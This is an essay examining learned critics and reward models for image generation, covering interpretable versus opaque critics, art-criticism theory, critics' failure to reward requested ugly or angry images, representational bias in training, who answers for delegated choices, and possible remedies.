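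The paper's prompt with named criteria puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may not have produced any reasoning before deciding. The evidence-first prompt instructs the judge to rely on its notes but still includes the summaries, which could affect the scores directly. The notes could also be biased. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

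### Accuracy, correction and false confidence

The measured loss in accuracy from using a readable critic varies, and in some comparisons the readable critic does better. Even so, a common objection to readable critics is that they are less accurate.

| Critic that shows its parts or can give reasons | Test | Its accuracy | Accuracy of a more opaque critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | RewardBench | 89.0% | 83.6% (the reward model it started from) |
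| Oprea and Bâra's best critic | Chat preferences | 83% | 72% (without the named inputs) |
| VisionReward | HPS v2's data | 81.7% | 83.5% (MPS) |
| VisionReward | New image pairs | 59.5% | 57.6% (PickScore) |
| GPT-4o as a judge | RewardBench | 83.3% | 83.6% (ArmoRM's starting model) |
| GPT-4o as a judge | HPS v2's data | 77.5% | 83.5% (MPS) |

ArmoRM gained most on difficult chat and reasoning, and lost 2.5 points on easy chat. But it was also trained on ratings that the ordinary reward model lacked, so the extra data may explain much of the gain. VisionReward's lead on new images was measured on only 500 pairs, too few to be sure of a difference of two points. Its accuracy also rose as the researchers added questions, so a list short enough to read at a glance would probably have been less accurate. Reward models built from sparse features also lost little accuracy, at least in the largest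 version. GPT-4o, the general-purpose judge, was clearly worse at predicting choices between images, but it is no longer a recent model.

Defenders of readable critics care more about being able to check and correct a critic. Wang and colleagues corrected ArmoRM's preference for length because they could see it in the named scores. Xu and colleagues used VisionReward's separate scores to train a video generator. When they chose training pairs by the total score, the generator's total rose from 4.30 to 4.52, but its score for matching the prompt fell slightly. When they used only pairs in which one video scored at least as high as the other on every dimension, the total rose to 4.57 and the prompt score improved as well. VisionReward supplied all these scores, so they don't show whether people would have noticed the improvement.

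Refitting VisionReward's weights also takes little data. VisionReward reached 77.6% on HPS v2's data with 200 choices between images and 81.3% with 4,000, after which more data didn't help. A service whose users have different tastes could fit its own weights, provided the existing questions cover what those users care about.

The stronger objection to fixed lists is that people choose the concepts before training, so the critic can't report a preference for anything that isn't among them. There is also a danger that readers will trust a reason more than a bare number. Many of RewardExplainer's reasons, for example, sounded convincing but failed the rewriting tests.

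VisionReward's questions cover topics such as symmetry, lighting and hands, but none are about where a scene is set or what kind of people appear in it. The critic could consistently score scenes in Lyon above scenes in Lagos, and reading all 61 questions and their weights would not reveal this preference for European settings.

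## What it means to delegate representational choices

An illustrator who publishes the picture that a critic ranked first puts her own name on it, including any choices she didn't know the critic had made. *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* raised this worry about artists in a single paragraph in 2021. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. The way a picture depicts its subject has a meaning of its own.
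2. Artists used to decide how to depict things, so they could answer for the result.
3. A learned critic now makes some of those decisions, and nobody sees which ones or why.
4. Artists may therefore put their names to depictions that they would have rejected.

Few people would dispute the first step, but it matters much more for some choices than for others. Whether a tiger faces left or right is rarely important, but if "self-portrait" nearly always produces a white man, the images imply that artists are usually white men.

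The second step holds only in a modest sense. A painter who has always drawn nurses as women may never have thought about it, so it is a stretch to say she decided to. But she can still answer for the choice, because if someone asks her why, she can think it over and then defend the habit or drop it.

The third step is partly true. When Cai and colleagues trained one video generator on critics with opposite preferences, the share of men in its videos changed a great deal, so critics do make representational choices. But a tester with enough counterfactual pairs can find many of them. The claim that nobody sees these choices is therefore more accurate for an artist with one picture than for a company with a research team.

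The conclusion follows, but nobody seems to have measured how often artists miss depictions they would have rejected. The known cases don't help much, because they are the ones that somebody noticed. Fernando, for example, saw the white men in the self-portraits and Rousseau in the jungle, so he could have thrown those pictures away.

### Assistants, chance and convention

Artists delegated choices long before 2021, as Fernando and colleagues acknowledge. Vera Molnar adjusted a computer program until it produced the effect she wanted. Jeff Koons had a hierarchy of assistants carry out his instructions, and later replaced some of the assistants with automated tools. Rousseau must have based his jungles on other people's ideas of them.

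An assistant differs from a learned critic because the artist can ask why a face came out as it did and request something different next time. Chance differs from a critic because it has no consistent bias. An artist who tosses a coin to decide each nurse's sex will draw about as many men as women over a career. Convention is more like a critic, since a painter can pick one up without noticing, much as CLIP learned associations from captions. But people can usually look up where a convention came from and find artists who rejected it.

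A critic can also reach far more people than any assistant. A thousand illustrators will have different habits, and a magazine that dislikes one illustrator's nurses can hire another. If each of the thousand makes one picture of a nurse with a generator that draws nurses as women 88% of the time, about 880 of the nurses will be women unless the illustrators ask for something else. Mannering and colleagues report that most of the open models on one leading image leaderboard have had some training on human preferences. Those models didn't all learn from the same critic, but critics with similar raters could push many of them in the same direction.

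A better objection is that the artist still selects the result. Fernando said his role was to supply the drawing program and the phrase, then to select, "and to be disappointed most of the time". Selection gives an artist control, but only over what she notices among the pictures that reach her. She could miss a bias toward showing nurses as women, because nothing looks wrong with one picture of a female nurse, or even with ten.

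Fernando seems to have been aware of this. After some friends discussed his pictures with him, he accepted that he had been judging the machine too much by his own idea of good art. He later kept sixteen consecutive results for "Jungle in the Tiger" to show the limits of his own choices. This lets viewers separate his taste from the system's, but they still can't see what the critic eliminated during each run. Two days later he thought the work was a mess and doubted his own judgement, and a week later he knew how to improve it, whereas the critic would have given the same pictures the same scores throughout.

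The reply about assistants also has a weakness, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, people who were supposed to judge image quality still tended to favour attractive faces. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, participants saw only real faces but believed that some were AI-generated. They were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive. A participant who said "this one looks more real" would have been sincere but left out part of the cause.

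An assistant's explanation may therefore be no more accurate than a judge model's rationale. It is still useful, because the artist can test it. If the assistant says he drew a woman because most of the client's nurses are women, the artist can check the staffing, and can expect him to draw a man when the client's staff are mostly men. She could test a judge model's rationale in the same way, but not a score given without reasons.

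### What reasons do in art criticism

Philosophers disagree about what an art critic's reasons are for. Cross's *Art Criticism as Practical Reasoning* discusses a 1949 essay in which Arnold Isenberg described a common view that criticism has three parts: a verdict that a work is good, a reason that names some quality it has, and a norm that any work with that quality is to that extent good.

It is hard to find norms that hold for every work. Cross gives the example of flatness, which the critic Clement Greenberg admired in Mondrian's paintings but which would be a fault in a sculpture by Donald Judd. A linear critic such as the LAION predictor does apply norms of a kind, because it gives each feature in the embedding the same weight in every picture. The network that makes the embedding can represent combinations, such as flatness in a painting, but the final calculation makes no exceptions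 to these weights.

Isenberg thought that a critic's reasons guide how people perceive a work. His example was a description of El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* as having a "wavelike contour". The phrase gives the reader "directions for perceiving", so that she looks for the contour and sees the figures as one pattern. It doesn't prove that the painting is good, since many bad paintings have wavy outlines.

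Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, argues that no list of ordinary features guarantees that a word such as "delicate" or "balanced" applies. One vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and gentle curves, while another with the same kinds of features is insipid. Ordinary features can rule a word out, though, since a painting made only of pale blue and grey bars can't be garish. Sibley still thinks it legitimate to ask why something is delicate, and says that a good critic often "puts his finger on" the feature responsible.

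In another paper, *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (2001), Sibley separates judgements of this kind from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. A score of 7.2 is only a verdict, so someone who disagrees with it doesn't know where to look in the work. Greenberg also gave a verdict when he called Mondrian's *Broadway Boogie Woogie* a little less than a masterpiece, but he added that the square pattern and white ground contained the rhythm of the orange squares too easily. A reader can look at the squares again, decide that the rhythm isn't contained at all, and reject the verdict, but still have gained a way of looking at the picture.

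Some philosophers object that Isenberg's account no longer describes reasoning. Cross remarks that if the aim is only to make people see a painting in a certain way, one might as well hit them on the head or give them special glasses. Cross answers that an art critic gives reasons for doing something, such as following El Greco's contour with one's eyes. On this account, a score can give someone a reason to look at one picture before another, but no reason to look at either in any particular way.

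A heat map directs viewers to an area of an image but doesn't show them what to look for there. It could highlight the outline of El Greco's figures, and viewers still wouldn't know from the map to look for a wave. A map may also be correct about the score but useless as criticism because it highlights something that isn't worth looking at, such as the two purple marks that raised the score of the drawing of an apple.

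A written rationale can help a viewer see a picture without explaining its grade. Suppose a judge model writes that the lamp in a picture draws the eye towards the nurse's hands. A viewer who looks again and sees this has learned something about the picture, even if the lamp had no effect on the grade. That is enough for Isenberg's purpose, but someone who wants to know why every nurse in the pictures is a woman needs a faithful explanation. The tests with swapped labels showed how little judges' reasons can reveal about what changed their verdicts.

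Art criticism is a conversation. Triple Ampersand's *The Work of Art in the Age of Cybernetic Criticism* (2022) describes a procedure from art-school teaching in which a critic says what the work is made of, describes the visible shapes and arrangements, and makes a reasoned guess at what it means. Other people respond, and opinions change. The essay argues that a machine critic would need to learn from reviews, theory and interviews as well as pictures. Preference models don't learn from those other sources, and an artist can't change a model's score by arguing with it.

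### Asking for an ugly picture

Artists sometimes want pictures that most people would dislike. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how critics handle such requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions, adding to each a request for two to four qualities that people usually mark down, such as poor lighting, dull colours or an unpleasant mood. They took the descriptions of these qualities from VisionReward's rating guidelines.

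Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. Seven critics scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model labelled which picture fitted that prompt better, and its labels agreed well with people's judgments. In one example, the rewritten prompt described a badly lit, noisy picture. HPSv3 scored the matching picture 0.17 and the polished picture made from the original caption 11.56.

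| Critic | Chose the better-fitting picture | Ranking measure (0.5 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.39 |

The percentages can mislead, because most of the published figures imply that the deliberately unbeautiful picture was the right answer about nine times in ten. A critic that always chose it would have done about as well as CLIP. The ranking measure avoids this problem by testing whether a critic favoured the unbeautiful picture more strongly when that picture fit better. CLIP and BLIP, neither of which had learned from human preferences, still did best on this measure, which suggests that the prompts weren't simply too difficult.

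A critic that gives the requested picture a lower score fails at part of what it was built to do, because the people who made choices for HPS v2 and ImageReward were supposed to consider fit to the prompt as well as which pictures they liked. Guo and colleagues are therefore a little generous when they say that the preference models succeed at finding pictures people like and that the problem is the goal itself.

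The critics had similar trouble with emotions. The researchers generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture above the happy one only 19% of the time. It did so 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's rates for the same three emotions were 96%, 79% and 95%.

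Generators trained on such critics can develop the same tendency. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1, with CLIP's score added to keep pictures close to the prompt. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made for the unbeautiful prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made for the ordinary caption. It could draw happy faces on request but mostly failed at angry, frightened and sad ones. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore also made more conventionally attractive pictures, but it didn't follow the unbeautiful prompts significantly less often than the original model did.

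The study's evidence from real pictures is weaker. HPSv3 scored 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur and grain an average of 5.9 points below clean AI pictures of the same subjects, even though the prompts asked for those effects. But the AI pictures differed from the photographs in many other ways. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures can score 10 to 15. However, a preference model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

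Guo and colleagues worry that people will adapt to these systems by learning to want what the generator makes well, which they call "reversed alignment". They argue for this but don't test it. Testing it would require following users over time to see whether their requests became more conventional.

### Who answers for the choice

Four groups of people contribute to a choice like this, and they know very different things about it. The raters know least. Someone paid a small amount to pick the prettier of two pictures can be held responsible for choosing carelessly or maliciously, but not for what a generator does with thousands of other people's choices.

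The people who build the critic decide who rates the pictures, what question the raters answer and which answers to discard. Guo and colleagues point out that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. HPSv3's makers also discarded pairs of pictures that annotators disagreed about, which may have included many angry portraits and grainy street scenes. Builders can at least say whose taste they measured. Taylor and colleagues cite a proposal that dataset makers should state whether they want to record many views or teach one.

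Developers who optimise a generator against the critic bear the most responsibility. They choose the critic and the strength of the penalty, which can determine whether a slight preference stays slight or produces women 88% of the time. They can also compare the generator's pictures before and after training, so they can't reasonably blame the raters for a shift they could have measured. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison. OpenAI could trace the source of its goblins only because it had the rewards and the training data.

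Users are responsible for what they publish, but how responsible depends on what they could have noticed. An illustrator who needs one picture of a nurse has little reason to suspect a pattern, while a publisher who orders a hundred for a textbook can check for one. Secrecy also limits what users can do. Taylor and colleagues note that the published description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions "filtered publicly available data" without explaining the filter, so an illustrator who wanted to avoid the LAION predictor couldn't tell from that description whether she had.

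### Giving the choice back

The simplest remedy is to put the choice in the prompt. "A male nurse in his fifties" leaves fewer choices to the critic than "a nurse". This works only for choices the user thinks of, and nobody can list every choice a picture involves. It also depends on the system following the prompt, which it failed to do with angry faces and with "a photo of an unattractive face". Guo and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana followed their prompts for unbeautiful images while still making conventional pictures well, so a generator can do both.

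A service could also show several different pictures instead of only the one with the highest score. The user might notice a choice she hadn't thought of. But this won't help if training has already removed the variety. If a generator draws men and women equally often, four pictures of nurses will include at least one man 94% of the time. If training has raised the share of women to 88%, the chance of seeing a man falls to 40%, and at 98% it falls to 8%. The service could vary the nurse's sex deliberately, but someone would have to decide which attributes to vary.

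Sliders return some choices to users more directly. Guo and colleagues describe AttriCtrl, which lets users set attributes such as brightness, detail and realism. It covers only a few attributes, and it doesn't offer deliberate ugliness.

A personal critic scores work according to its user's taste. A photographer who likes grain could train one on her own choices so that it wouldn't mark grain down. She still wouldn't know why it ranked one picture first, and it might keep favoring what she liked last year. Flux Krea, which its makers tuned to their team's taste to avoid the usual AI look, followed prompts for unbeautiful images best of the Flux versions that Guo and colleagues tested. That is mildly encouraging for critics trained on a particular taste, but the result may be due to Flux Krea's different base model.

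A critic for a whole community would need fewer choices from each person, but it would average over disagreements within the community. Taylor and colleagues caution more generally that including more of a community's pictures in the training data could worsen the harms these systems already cause.

They instead recommend replacing the evaluation's single measure of beauty with several descriptions of what different people value. Reporting each group's ratings separately would distinguish a picture that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre, which LAION's averages couldn't do. But a developer who needs a single number for training still has to combine the ratings and choose how much weight to give each group.

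### A critic for cultural accuracy

*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* tries to teach a critic about details that a prompt leaves out but local people would expect. For example, a Hindu wedding usually has a sacred fire, and a traditional Chinese meal is more likely to involve chopsticks than forks. The researchers gave a small vision-language model a fixed instruction to consider family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates, and trained it on pairs of generated pictures for prompts about ten countries, including Iran, Brazil and Poland. They also fed an early representation of the picture directly into the final scoring step, because later layers can lose small objects.

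The new critic chose the picture that people had judged more culturally fitting 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, 72.5% for GPT-4o, 68.0% for PickScore and 52.6% for a score based on CLIP, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers had dropped about 9% of the pairs because people's ratings of the two pictures were too close. Only the new critic had trained on pairs selected this way, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of its lead.

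Removing the cultural instruction lowered accuracy to 74.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the instruction directs the critic to cultural details. But they removed it only after training, so the critic may have done worse simply because its input looked unfamiliar. Training a second version without the instruction would show which explanation is right.

The examples also leave unclear how much of what the critic learned is cultural. Annotators rejected a picture of a Japanese festival partly because the sticks weren't hitting the drums, which would be a mistake anywhere. They rejected a picture of feijoada, a Brazilian black bean stew, because it seemed to contain peas, a mistake that clearly takes cultural knowledge to notice. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of mistake would show how much of the 83.5% comes from cultural knowledge.

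This critic changes which pictures score well, but it gives no more explanation than the others. The annotator who rejected the stew wrote down what was wrong with it, which an artist could use to fix the picture. The critic gave only scores, 1.38 and 0.87 for the two pictures. The researchers left out written reasons partly for speed, since the critic takes 0.21 seconds per picture, compared with 2.82 for VQAScore. They haven't yet trained a generator on the scores, but one trained that way might put a sacred fire in every Hindu wedding and remove the forks from every Chinese kitchen.

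### Three neutral critics

Making a critic neutral still requires a choice about representation. Suppose a generator draws nurses as women 80% of the time, and women make up 90% of the nurses in the user's country. A developer could reasonably call any of three policies neutral. The table shows the score gap each policy requires, calculated from the formula for training with a penalty at β = 0.1.

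| Policy | Women after training | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the nurse's sex | 80% | None |
| Draw men and women equally | 50% | 0.14 in favour of men |
| Match the workforce | 90% | 0.08 in favour of women |

A developer has to choose how a critic treats sex when it scores pictures of nurses, even if only by doing nothing. Ignoring sex seems the most neutral option, but it keeps whatever imbalance the generator already had. Favoring equal numbers of men and women misrepresents the profession as it is, while favoring realistic proportions shows men who might become nurses few pictures of male nurses.

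Some critics are still better than others. When a user asks for an angry face, a critic that scores a smiling one higher is wrong by the user's own standard, and we can say so without a theory of neutrality. When the user leaves a choice open, there is no such standard, but the developer can still say which policy it picked and let the user change it. An app that makes pictures of nurses could offer the policies in all three rows of the table as settings.
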